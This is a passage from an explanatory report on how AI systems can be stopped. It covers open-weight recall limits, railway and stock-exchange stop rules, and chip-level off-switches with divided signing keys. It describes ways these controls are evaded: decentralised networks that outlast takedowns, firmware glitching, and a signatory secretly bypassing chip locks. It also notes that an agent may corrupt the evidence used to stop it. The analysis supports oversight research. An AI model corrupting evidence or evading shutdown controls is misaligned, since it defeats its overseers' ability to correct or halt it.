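Google didn't think a recall of Gemma was justified and never tried one, so the case can't show how far a determined publisher would get. Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) reports that Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not for consumers or factual questions. In a letter described in Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), the company added that the model would invent similar claims about people of any political view.

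The Center for Data Innovation's *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025) agreed. It reported that the model gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question about several Democratic senators. It called a complete shutdown an overreaction because developers use these models for tasks such as customer service, which need no political knowledge. Blackburn answered the general defence by saying that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent accusations when asked the same question, so Google knew how to prevent them. Her reply is a good argument for better safeguards before release, but a weaker one for shutting down customer-service tools whose users don't ask about senators.

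The Gemma case also fits a pattern in Perez's incident data. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, Perez found that cases of false information mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to stop the system, while cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technology to stop it. Every holder of Gemma could turn off their own copy, but nobody had ready authority to make them all do so. A court could perhaps order one company to stop spreading a false claim, but it would have to deal with the holders one at a time.

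### Partial controls that survive release

Several controls still work after publication. They belong to different people, and each leaves some copies running.

| Control | Who holds it | What one use can stop | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files from a model hub | The hub, or the account that published them | New downloads from that page | Existing copies and other download sites |
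| Ending a hosted service | Each cloud host | Use by that host's customers | Other hosts and private machines |
| Revoking a licence | The publisher, if the licence allows it | One licensee's use, if the licensee obeys | Everyone else's copies |
| Publishing a security notice | Anyone who finds a fault | Use by holders who read it and act | All other copies |
| Cutting off a computing cluster | Its owner, its power supplier or a government with authority over them | Everything running on the cluster | Copies on other machines |

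A hub can slow a model's spread faster than anyone else, but it has to act early. Hugging Face requires users to log in and accept Google's licence before they download Gemma 3, but it approves requests immediately, so the step does little to screen users. Removing the original would leave its derivatives available unless the hub found and deleted those too. With 100,000 derivatives, some under names that don't mention Gemma, it would probably miss many.

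Cloud hosts can see more of what is running on the services they operate themselves. But if a customer rents an empty server and loads the weights onto it, the host may not know which model is running, or even that the server is running a model.

A security notice could in principle reach every holder, because it needs no contract and no list of users, but it relies on people to act. Google's terms allow the company to update Gemma, but an update doesn't change copies already on other people's disks. Experience with ordinary software is discouraging. By late May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched few of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though they presumably wanted their software to be safe. Somebody using a model for fraud would have no reason to install a safer version.

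### Revoking one licence

A publisher can claim stronger powers over its users in its license terms. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma 3 and earlier versions, let the company end the agreement with anyone who breaks it. That person must then delete every copy and derivative, including any other model trained to imitate Gemma. Google also reserves the right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise".

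The remote part of that clause has little practical effect on a downloaded copy, because the files have no connection to Google. The company would have to learn of the breach, identify the user and, if the user ignored it, probably go to court in California. Google also needs a breach to cancel a licence, so it could not cancel the licences of people who had followed the rules, even if it discovered a dangerous fault in Gemma.

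Ending one company's licence also does not end the licences of those who received the model from it. Suppose a software company gives Gemma to 50 customers and then breaks the terms. Google can require the company to delete its copies, but each customer accepted the agreement separately by using the model. As the terms are worded, the customers could keep using it as long as they followed the terms themselves.

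California's AI Transparency Act makes revocation compulsory in one situation. The Act took effect in 2026, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. It requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden label in their systems' output, identifying the provider and the system. The California Legislature's *SB 942* limits the label requirement to images, video and audio, so it does not apply to Gemma 3, which produces only text.

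Suppose a provider covered by the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* publishes the weights of an image generator, and an advertising agency modifies its copy so that it can no longer add the label. The Act requires the provider to have a contract that obliges the agency to keep the labelling function. Once the provider knows about the change, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the agency must stop using the system. A thousand other licensees who left the function in place can continue using the system, and so can someone who copied the agency's modified version, if the provider hasn't discovered them.

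This is a narrow stop with a clear trigger and a deadline, and it doesn't harm customers who did nothing wrong. But the duty begins only when the provider knows of the breach, and revocation gives the provider no way to check that the agency has stopped. Revocation works best against an established business with a reputation and assets to lose.

Some publishers are giving up even this power. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants permanent permission to copy and modify the work. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* contrasts this licence with Google's more restrictive earlier terms. Developers benefit because Google can't later change the conditions on which they built their products. But the licence doesn't require users to delete the model after misuse. A provider covered by California's law must be able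 to revoke the licence for an image generator, so it would probably need different terms.

### Large clusters, and networks without them

The remaining control depends on the cost of running a model for many people. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing weights does not by itself spread a model's abilities on a large scale. Serving many users takes specialised chips, which cost more than most people can afford and are usually in large clusters. A government that could not find every copy could still find the clusters and order their owners to stop running the model. Perez proposes an emergency authority that would let officials order this kind of stop at the infrastructure level.

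How well this works depends on the size of the model and the kind of harm. It could stop a service that used a very large model to run a million agents, but not a 14-gigabyte version of Gemma on a laptop, and a hundred thousand people with laptops could do a great deal of harm without a cluster. Controls built into chips might work on private machines too, but only if manufacturers installed them. A cluster owner who can identify and stop one model's jobs has much better control than an official who can only have power cut to the whole cluster.

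Kryś and colleagues warn that peer-to-peer networks might remove this last point of intervention. They distinguish distributed training, in which one company coordinates its own data centres and can stop the work, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers over the internet without a central coordinator.

Both use data parallelism. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the groups then combine what their copies have learned. Normally they do this so often that they need extremely fast connections. Newer methods let them communicate less, often by a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. When the startup Prime Intellect coordinated the training of the model INTELLECT-1 across several continents, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

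A fully peer-to-peer network would also have no central server to combine the results. Its machines would check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, admit new machines without anyone's approval and reorganise when one failed. This ability to recover from faults would make the network hard to stop. If the police seized a tenth of the machines, the rest would reorganise as they would after any other breakdown.

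By July 2025, nobody had built a fully decentralised training network. Startups had trained models with about 10 billion weights over the internet, which did worse on tests than conventional models of the same size. The startups had raised an estimated $145 million, and one of them, Prime Intellect, hoped to match o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, by the end of that year. Such networks can therefore do at least as much in 2026 as they could in July 2025, and probably more. The potential supply of machines is large. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, although protein simulation is much easier to divide among distant computers than AI training is.

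Whether these models can be stopped depends less on how large they become than on whether a network still needs a coordinator. If one company runs the server that assigns the work, a court can order that company to turn it off. The warning from Kryś and colleagues applies fully only once the network's members can carry on without that server.

Inference, or running a finished model, matters more for recall than training does, because people can already download finished models. In peer-to-peer inference, members would split a model too large for any one of their computers, and each computer would pass its results to the next. Kryś and colleagues note that developers were working on this in 2025. The main problem is that the computers must exchange data for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and the methods that make training practical over slow connections don't solve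 it.

Suppose ten home computers each run part of a model, and passing data from one to the next takes 50 milliseconds. One token then takes at least half a second, and an answer of 650 tokens, or about 500 words, takes more than five minutes. Few people would wait that long for a chatbot, but an agent could work overnight at that speed. A peer-to-peer network too slow for a commercial service might therefore still keep a harmful agent running after every cloud company had refused to host it.

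### Protection from a cut-off, and the loss of a recall

The best argument for open weights is that because no one can recall the model, no one can take it away from its users. If the clinic company ran its purchasing agent on downloaded weights, its clerk could still have the agent stopped, but an order to the publisher like the one in June 2026 would not cut it off. After the Gemma removal, VentureBeat similarly advised businesses to save their work before a provider withdraws a model.

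Protection from recall matters most to users with little influence over the provider. According to Google, Ukraine has used Gemma to automate state licensing, and an Indian project has adapted it to the country's 22 official languages. Neither should lose its software over a complaint by one American senator. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could keep a few large companies from gaining too much economic and political power.

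This protection has limits. A company that relies on someone else's cloud can still lose its server, and a company that runs its own servers needs the machines and the staff to run them. An old copy also gets no fixes unless its holder installs them.

The case against open-weight release rests on faults and abuses discovered afterward. Gemma 3 supports more than 140 languages, but Google acknowledges on the model's Hugging Face page that its safety evaluations used only English prompts. If a hosted model gave dangerous medical advice in another language, its publisher could block such questions for everyone that day. If Gemma 3 did so, Google could correct the version on its own servers and publish a warning, but the faulty copies held by others would remain.

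Deliberate misuse is worse, because a local stop depends on an operator who wants the system to work properly. The clerk at the clinics wants the wrong orders to end, but when someone uses an open model to produce false accusations, that person is the operator and the only one who can shut it off. The victims can only defend themselves, as Hugging Face did.

How much it matters that no one can recall open models depends on how dangerous their abilities are. Epoch AI's *Gemma 3 27B* scores the model at 130 on an index that combines more than 42 tests of ability. Epoch gave GPT-4 about 126 on the same index for its performance in 2023, and gave 167 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026. Gemma 3 is therefore much closer to the best model of 2023 than to the best of 2026, and being unable to recall it has so far caused little harm beyond false statements of the kind Blackburn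 found.

That comparison exaggerates the gap between open and closed models in general, because Google designed Gemma to be small. Hugging Face was already able to use an open-weight model to analyze the July attack. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the agents that carried out the attack. If they do, people with no interest in stopping such agents will be able to run them.

While the gap lasts, it gives defenders time. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a hosted model, when the developer can still withdraw the model and software companies can repair the weaknesses the ability exposes. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by the risk it adds to what already exists, and think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the leading models and defences improve. A publisher can create a similar delay by offering its model only as a hosted service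 for some months before releasing the weights. Users won't find every fault in that time, but the publisher can still recall the model over any they do find.

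## How railways and stock exchanges divide the power to stop

Everyone who runs an open-weight model can stop their own copy, but nothing coordinates those stops. Railways and stock exchanges also rely on the people closest to a problem to stop things first, but both have added wider stops and rules for when to use them. British railways have been revising their rules since the 1860s, and American exchanges since the crash of October 1987.

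### Why one train cannot stop alone

Signals keep trains on a shared track apart by letting only one at a time into each stretch of line. When a train halts, the trains behind it must halt too, or they may hit it. Perez, who treats the railway as a bridge between older machines and AI agents, describes how crews managed this before radio, using the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. The guard of a stranded train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat that as a danger signal. Drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried detonators, so any of them could stop the next train.

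London Underground now divides this work among passengers, drivers and a control centre, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Passengers can pull an alarm handle. The driver watches the line ahead and can brake the train, which normally runs automatically. Signallers in the control centre can keep other trains out of the area. A service controller manages the whole line and can cut the current to the track. This protects anyone who has climbed down onto the track, but can also strand other trains on the same supply.

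### The alarm and the decision to halt

An 1868 law gave British passengers a way to speak to the crew but no way to brake the train. A later alarm handle, described in a 1933 rule book, carried the words "to stop train pull handle" and a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. The rules have since moved away from direct passenger control. Passengers must now have a way to reach someone "in a position to take appropriate action", and the current technical standard lets the driver keep the train moving until it reaches a safe place.

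The main reason not to stop a train in a tunnel is that staff and firefighters can't easily get there to deal with smoke or a sick passenger. Needless stops also delay other trains on a shared line. Perez cites Greater Anglia, a British operator that recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

On London Underground trains, any passenger can pull the alarm handle. If any part of the train is at a platform, this automatically applies the emergency brake. Otherwise, the train continues to the next station, and the driver can talk to the passengers on the way.

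### Holland Park, August 2013

This rule worked as designed at Holland Park station on 25 August 2013 and left several hundred people locked in a smoky train. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, and a controller intended to let the passengers off at Holland Park. According to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), the controllers had 73 seconds to radio the driver and hold the train there, but nobody did. Investigators could not establish why, although two controllers were changing shifts at the time.

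The train had moved about five metres when a passenger pulled the alarm. Most of it was still at the platform, so it braked at once, with the front of the first carriage in the tunnel. If the whole train had been at the platform, the rules would have required the driver to open the doors before looking for the cause. But a passenger stepping out in the tunnel could touch a live rail, so he had to investigate first.

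The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". They pulled seven alarms in almost three minutes, but he mistook the new ones for the first alarm sounding again. He then went to look without his handheld radio. The controllers could see on camera that people were climbing out between the carriages, but they couldn't reach him. About 13 people, including children, had climbed over barriers to the platform by the time he opened the doors, just under four minutes after the train stopped.

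Nobody reported an injury. The smoke came mainly from a faulty motor, and RAIB judged that the passengers were at virtually no risk from fire. They were probably in more danger of falling onto the track as they escaped. Another train stalled in the tunnel behind them, and the westbound service stopped for 19 minutes. The alarm stopped the train quickly but left it in an unsafe state. A radio call a minute earlier would have kept its doors alongside the platform.

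In May 2023 the same rule stopped a train at Clapham Common with two of its six carriages in the tunnel. About 100 of its roughly 500 passengers escaped through windows or the doors between carriages. A 2015 letter from the rail safety regulator had already recorded all six Holland Park recommendations as "Implemented" (Eyles, 2015, *RAIB Report*). One of them called for a review and better design of the alarm system, but RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* shows that London Underground proposed no further action after the review.

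London Underground had also used Holland Park as an example in staff training for some years, but RAIB (2024) investigators thought it might have failed to retain the lesson. According to Stewart (2025) in *RAIB Report*, two of the three recommendations made after Clapham Common were still open in April 2025. Separating the alarm from the decision therefore requires the people who decide to practise regularly, and they may have few real emergencies to learn from.

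### Three layers of stops in American share trading

On American stock exchanges, the controls closest to the source of a bad order are the broker's own. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), these brokers must have controls that block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that appear mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

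The second layer pauses trading in one company's shares. The exchanges added it after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 9% and recovered within minutes, and some shares traded for as little as a penny. Under the current system, called Limit Up/Limit Down, each stock has a band of permitted prices. If a stock's price reaches either end of its band, trading in it can pause while other stocks keep trading.

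The third layer halts the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

### Knight Capital's missed stop

The broker's own layer failed at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. The eighth still held an old, defective program. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and kept sending these after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It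 lost over $460 million.

Knight had warnings and limits, but neither could stop the server. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. Knight ended the morning with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups had one for some strategies.

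Knight's staff could have disconnected the servers without anyone's permission. But they had no instructions on when to do so, and they tried to find the fault while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then started making the same mistake. Stopping first and diagnosing afterwards would have cost Knight some legitimate business that morning, but far less than $460 million.

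The error also affected other investors, some of whom bought or sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. The rule had been in force for about a year when the error occurred, so a legal duty to have a local stop does not ensure that a firm builds one that works.

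### The market-wide halts of March 2020

The widest layer, the market-wide circuit breaker, halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body reviewed the halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time of the 7% fall | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
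| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, a shared data service sent a message that the index had crossed the threshold, and each exchange then halted the stocks listed on it. Together they halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds without waiting for an official to decide. Reopening auctions began exactly 15 minutes later, and within another 15 minutes every stock in the index had reopened.

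The system was weakest where it relied on people. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures contracts based on the index, does not receive the automatic message. Its staff heard of each halt on a conference call and manually halted trading about a minute later. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

A fixed rule can also trigger a halt on little evidence. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. An official might have waited a few minutes for more reliable prices. The Working Group considered preventing halts so soon after the opening but decided against it, partly because the reopening auctions had worked well.

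Regulators and exchanges needed decades to find a suitable threshold. The 1988 rules halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points and again at 400 points, which equalled 12% and 19% at the time. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the figures early in 1997, but that October a fall of only 4.5% halted the market, and a second halt closed it for the day at about 7%. Nearly everyone judged both stops wrongful.

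The market's fall in the flash crash of 2010 never reached the exchanges' first threshold, which was 10% at the time, so they lowered it to 7%. The exchanges also rely on one company to calculate the index, and an error in its calculation could halt all of them by mistake or leave them all running when they should halt. The MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index as well.

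### Whether a halt speeds up the fall

Because the threshold is public, traders who see the index nearing a 7% fall may sell at once so that the halt doesn't trap them, and their sales help push the index to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. A committee advising the SEC cited some evidence of it in China in 2016 and recommended returning the first American threshold to 10%.

*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus in research on price limits for individual stocks and contracts, with signs of the effect in South Korean shares but none in US Treasury bond futures. MIT Sloan describes a model by Chen and his co-authors in which adding a market-wide circuit breaker generally lowered prices. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in simulations that a halt can limit a fall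 caused by mistaken orders, but cites earlier work showing that some traders hurry to sell as an index nears its limit.

The evidence from March 2020 also conflicts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. It also quotes the New York Stock Exchange's reply that, on three of the four days, the market stabilised near 7% for most of the rest of the day. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because prices kept falling after the halts, and drew no conclusion about 20%.

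The exchanges and their trade association have an interest in defending their system, and four halts are too few to show whether the magnet effect exists. On three of the days, futures prices had already fallen by their 5% overnight limit before the stock market opened, so bad news from the night explains most of the rush. The index fell gradually to the threshold only on 18 March, over about two hours of trading. The magnet effect is therefore a plausible drawback of publishing a trigger, but its size in the American market is unknown.

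### What carries over to AI

The broker's layer is the easiest to copy. The clinic company could set a nightly spending limit for its purchasing agent and have its payment system refuse anything above it. Knight's losses show that such a limit should block orders automatically, because one that relies on somebody watching a screen can fail when it is most needed.

Separating the alarm from the decision, as the railway does, suits a stop that would affect other people. The clerk can safely halt her own company's agent at almost any point, so there is little reason to take that power away from her. But she can't judge whether the model is failing at other companies. She could raise an alarm with its provider, which would then have to decide whether to suspend that function for everyone. For an agent that reroutes electricity, even a local stop may need a trained operator to time it, because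 halting halfway through a switching operation could cause a power cut.

This kind of alarm helps only if someone able to act receives it and answers. The passengers at Holland Park panicked partly because they saw no response, and Knight's emails went to people who didn't treat them as warnings. A rule could require the provider to acknowledge the clerk's alarm and decide within a set time. If the provider didn't answer, the rule could follow the old detonator rule and treat silence as a reason to stop, at least for the function she had reported.

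A market-wide halt is much harder to imitate because AI harms have no equivalent of the S&P 500. The index combines the whole market into one number that everyone accepts, and it updates every second. Harm from AI includes lost money, injuries and false accusations, which have no common unit and may take weeks to appear. Perez notes that the evidence for stopping an AI agent comes largely from the company that runs it, and that the agent may corrupt that evidence.

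Operators' reports could serve as a substitute trigger, but the rule, though clear, would be easy to abuse. Suppose a provider had to suspend a function for an hour whenever ten unrelated customers reported the same fault. A competitor or a prankster could file ten false reports with little effort, whereas pushing the S&P 500 down by 7% would take an enormous amount of selling. The provider would have to verify who was reporting and check some of the evidence, which would bring back much of the delay and discretion that a fixed trigger is meant to remove.

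Operators might also rush to act near the threshold, as traders do. A company that saw nine reports on a public counter could tell its agent to place a month's orders before a tenth report triggered the stop. Keeping the count secret would prevent this, but customers could no longer check that the provider had followed its own rule.

The fixed duration needs changing too. A 15-minute pause may give frightened traders enough time to reconsider, but it won't repair a faulty model, and an automatic restart could bring the fault back. A fixed period would work better as a deadline for renewing the stop, as it would for orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. At Holland Park, the train moved again only after firefighters had confirmed it was not on fire and staff had tested it.

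A trading halt also does less harm than many AI stops would. Investors can't sell for 15 minutes, but nobody's treatment or electricity depends directly on the exchange being open. Exchanges can undo some trades that go through after a halt begins. The options markets cancelled about 5,000 of them after the March 2020 halts, but nobody could cancel a drug dose or a leaked file that way.

Railways and stock exchanges also have boundaries that AI lacks. One control centre supervises the track used by every train on a line, and American share trading goes through exchanges and brokers that the SEC can regulate. Copies of a model can run in many countries, and no comparable exchange handles those on private machines. An American trigger could bind a provider in the United States, which might then cut off hospitals abroad that had no say in the rule. The trigger would not affect a foreign company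 running downloaded weights, even if its copies were causing the harm.

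## Off-switches in AI chips and the division of their keys

Engineers have designed AI chips that would stop working unless someone kept renewing their permission to run. Whoever held the signing key could halt a chip by declining to renew its permission, even on a private server that no exchange or regulator supervises. This would partly address the lack of control over open-weight models, but the keyholder could also halt AI systems at hospitals and banks that use the same chips. The usual safeguard is to divide the key among several holders, which could make a mistaken shutdown more or less likely depending on what happens when they disagree.

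### How a chip would check its licence

A chip's owner controls what reaches it, so a command to stop is easy to block. Somebody with a smuggled chip could unplug the network cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. The chip then stops unless a new permission arrives, so unplugging the cable would not keep it running.

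*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the most detailed design. The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block controls something simple that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each also stores an allowance, the number of operations it may still perform. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, so the chip does no useful work until licences arrive.

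To get a licence, a block generates a long random number, called a nonce, that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, the person or body that decides whether the chip may run. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a private key, a secret code kept away from the chip. The signature is the licence, and the owner returns it to the block.

The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer builds into the circuit. This key can't create signatures, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would help forge a licence. An old licence won't work either, because it matches an earlier nonce. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's calculations fail.

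Petrie uses thousands of blocks because a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip they control. Ten thousand would take up only about 0.5% of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. But more blocks also make accidental stops more likely, since a fault in one block can spoil the whole chip's results. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given month, faults would disable about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks every month. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects manufacturers to prevent this as they do with a chip's other circuits.

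Declining to renew a licence doesn't stop a chip at once. Petrie suggests licences last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. A licence with three days left would have outlasted the 58-hour intrusion at Hugging Face. A licence's allowance also falls with use rather than time, so an owner could leave a chip idle and save the allowance for later. A power cut resets the allowance to zero, so a data centre would need fresh licences before it could resume work.

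Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues also developed a broader proposal, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG), for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything entering and leaving. This processor could require a licence for all work or only some, such as training a very large model. The security blocks are cruder because they halt whatever the chip is doing, whether it is running a harmful agent or analysing hospital scans. Petrie suggests later versions could license particular models.

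Even the flexHEG processor could not detect a user's intentions, such as whether someone using a model to search software for flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Fable 5's classifiers.

### What exists and what is only a design

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a chip with Petrie's security blocks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and classes embedded off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari rates requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start as "speculative", partly because nobody has settled what should happen when one of them doesn't respond. Petrie's current projects at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, include building hardware off-switches, according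 to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie*.

Several of the necessary parts are already on sale. Before it starts, the H100 checks that its firmware, the basic software that runs the chip, has a valid signature. It can also prove to an outsider how it is configured, and it counts the operations it performs. Intel sells processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Ansari compares these to a design from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expires.

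The fastest route would be to add a licence check to the firmware of existing chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that this protection is weaker. Someone with physical access to the chip can sometimes make it accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing its power supply just as it checks a signature. The manufacturer would also have to cooperate, because the chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

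New hardware would be safer but would take longer to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the work began now, licensed chips would come to dominate such development sometime between mid-2030 and late 2034.

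Older chips could keep running finished models for much longer. The clinic company's purchasing agent doesn't need the newest hardware, and neither does someone using an open model for fraud. The flexHEG proposal would also exclude personal devices, so it would not stop a small version of Gemma on a laptop. A chip licence would therefore mainly stop large-scale work in data centres.

### Dividing the key among five holders

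A single authoriser for every chip would be a global controller, and anyone who stole its private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie therefore recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the key. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for approving firmware updates this way. It accepts an update once it has counted k valid signatures, ignoring those from unauthorised signers and repeat signatures from the same person.

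An example with invented numbers shows how k, the number of approvals required, affects a stop. Suppose five people hold keys and at least k of them must approve a stop. When a stop is needed, each person fails to approve it with probability 0.1. When it isn't needed, each wrongly approves it with probability 0.05. These mistakes are independent.

If three approvals are required, a needed stop fails when at least three holders fail to act:

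10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The first term covers the ten ways exactly three of the five can fail, the second covers the five ways exactly four can fail, and the last covers all five failing. A wrongful stop happens when at least three holders wrongly approve it. If each holder has a 0.05 chance of doing so, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.0012.

| Approvals needed to stop | Chance of a missed stop | Chance of a wrongful stop |
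|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0012 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.0000003 |

If any one holder can order a stop, the group almost never misses one but makes a wrongful stop nearly a quarter of the time. If all five must agree, wrongful stops practically disappear, but the group misses 41% of the stops it should make. Requiring three approvals keeps both errors below 1%, whereas a single holder would miss 10% of needed stops and wrongly order one 5% of the time. However, reaching three people and persuading them takes time.

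These results depend heavily on the holders making their mistakes independently. Requiring more approvals does almost nothing against a cause that affects every holder. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that something pushes all five into a wrongful stop together, such as a false report they all believe or a government that threatens them all. The chance of a wrongful stop then rises about tenfold, to 0.011, if three approvals are required, and more than 30,000-fold, from 0.0000003 to 0.01, if all five are required.

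The chance of a missed stop is just as sensitive to shared errors. If there is a 1% chance that all five keyholders overlook a danger for the same reason, the chance of a missed stop under the one-approval rule rises from 0.00001 to about 0.01. Who holds the keys therefore matters at least as much as how many must sign. Five executives at Anthropic would all have faced the same order and penalties in June 2026. Keyholders in different countries, with different employers and sources of information, would be harder to pressure or mislead together, though they might also take longer to agree.

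### When silence stops the chips

The table assumes that the chips keep running until enough holders approve a stop. An expiring licence reverses this, because the chips stop unless enough holders approve their continued use. If renewal needs m signatures from n holders, the chips stop once too few willing holders remain. This takes

n − m + 1

refusals. With five holders and three signatures required, three refusals leave only two willing holders, so the chips stop. If all five must sign, a single refusal is enough.

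Requiring unanimity therefore has opposite effects in the two systems. If every holder must approve a stop, no holder can impose one alone, but if every holder must approve a renewal, any one of them can stop every chip, and the chance of a wrongful stop rises from 0.0000003 to 0.23. For a stop to need unanimous support under the renewal system, any single signature must be enough to renew the licence. That brings back the 41% chance of missing a needed stop, since one holder who continues to sign keeps the chips running.

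Expiring licences also mean that a holder who is ill, loses a key or can't get online counts towards stopping the chips, just like one who refuses to sign. If this doubles each holder's chance of wrongly withholding a signature, from 0.05 to 0.1, the unanimity rule wrongly stops the chips 41% of the time. Permanently losing a key is worse, because under unanimity it would disable every chip that depends on that key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives a thief another target.

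Each renewal is another chance for a mistake. If a renewal that needs three of five signatures wrongly fails with probability 0.0012, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is about 0.5% with four renewals and about 35% with daily renewals. Short licences let the key holders stop a dangerous system sooner, but they make accidental stops much more common unless each renewal is very reliable.

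Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recognise that one signatory could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the others. They consider this especially dangerous if a country has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. In their basic arrangement, the rules the chips enforce expire after, for example, three months. New rules need every signatory's approval, but a majority can extend the old ones. One country could therefore block a new restriction without shutting anything down.

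Requiring a majority offers little protection in a small group. If there are three signatories, any two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Letting a single signatory extend the rules would remove that threat, but if all three agreed on stricter rules, one could secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signatory's private key in a secure processor that tracks what it has signed and won't sign conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to further research.

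A gentler default would do more to reduce the harm from a refusal. A flexHEG chip with an expired licence could fall back to a basic set of permitted work, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights, instead of stopping completely. The set might include work on small clusters of chips and the use of models that the signatories had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using its approved triage model during a dispute over new training runs.

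This default has a weakness, which is that nobody can reliably change it later. If the basic permissions contain a loophole, owners who benefit from it have no reason to install a correction. If the signatories permanently approve a model and later learn it is dangerous, they can't stop it on those chips, much as a publisher can't recall an open-weight model.

### Separate keys for owners and regions

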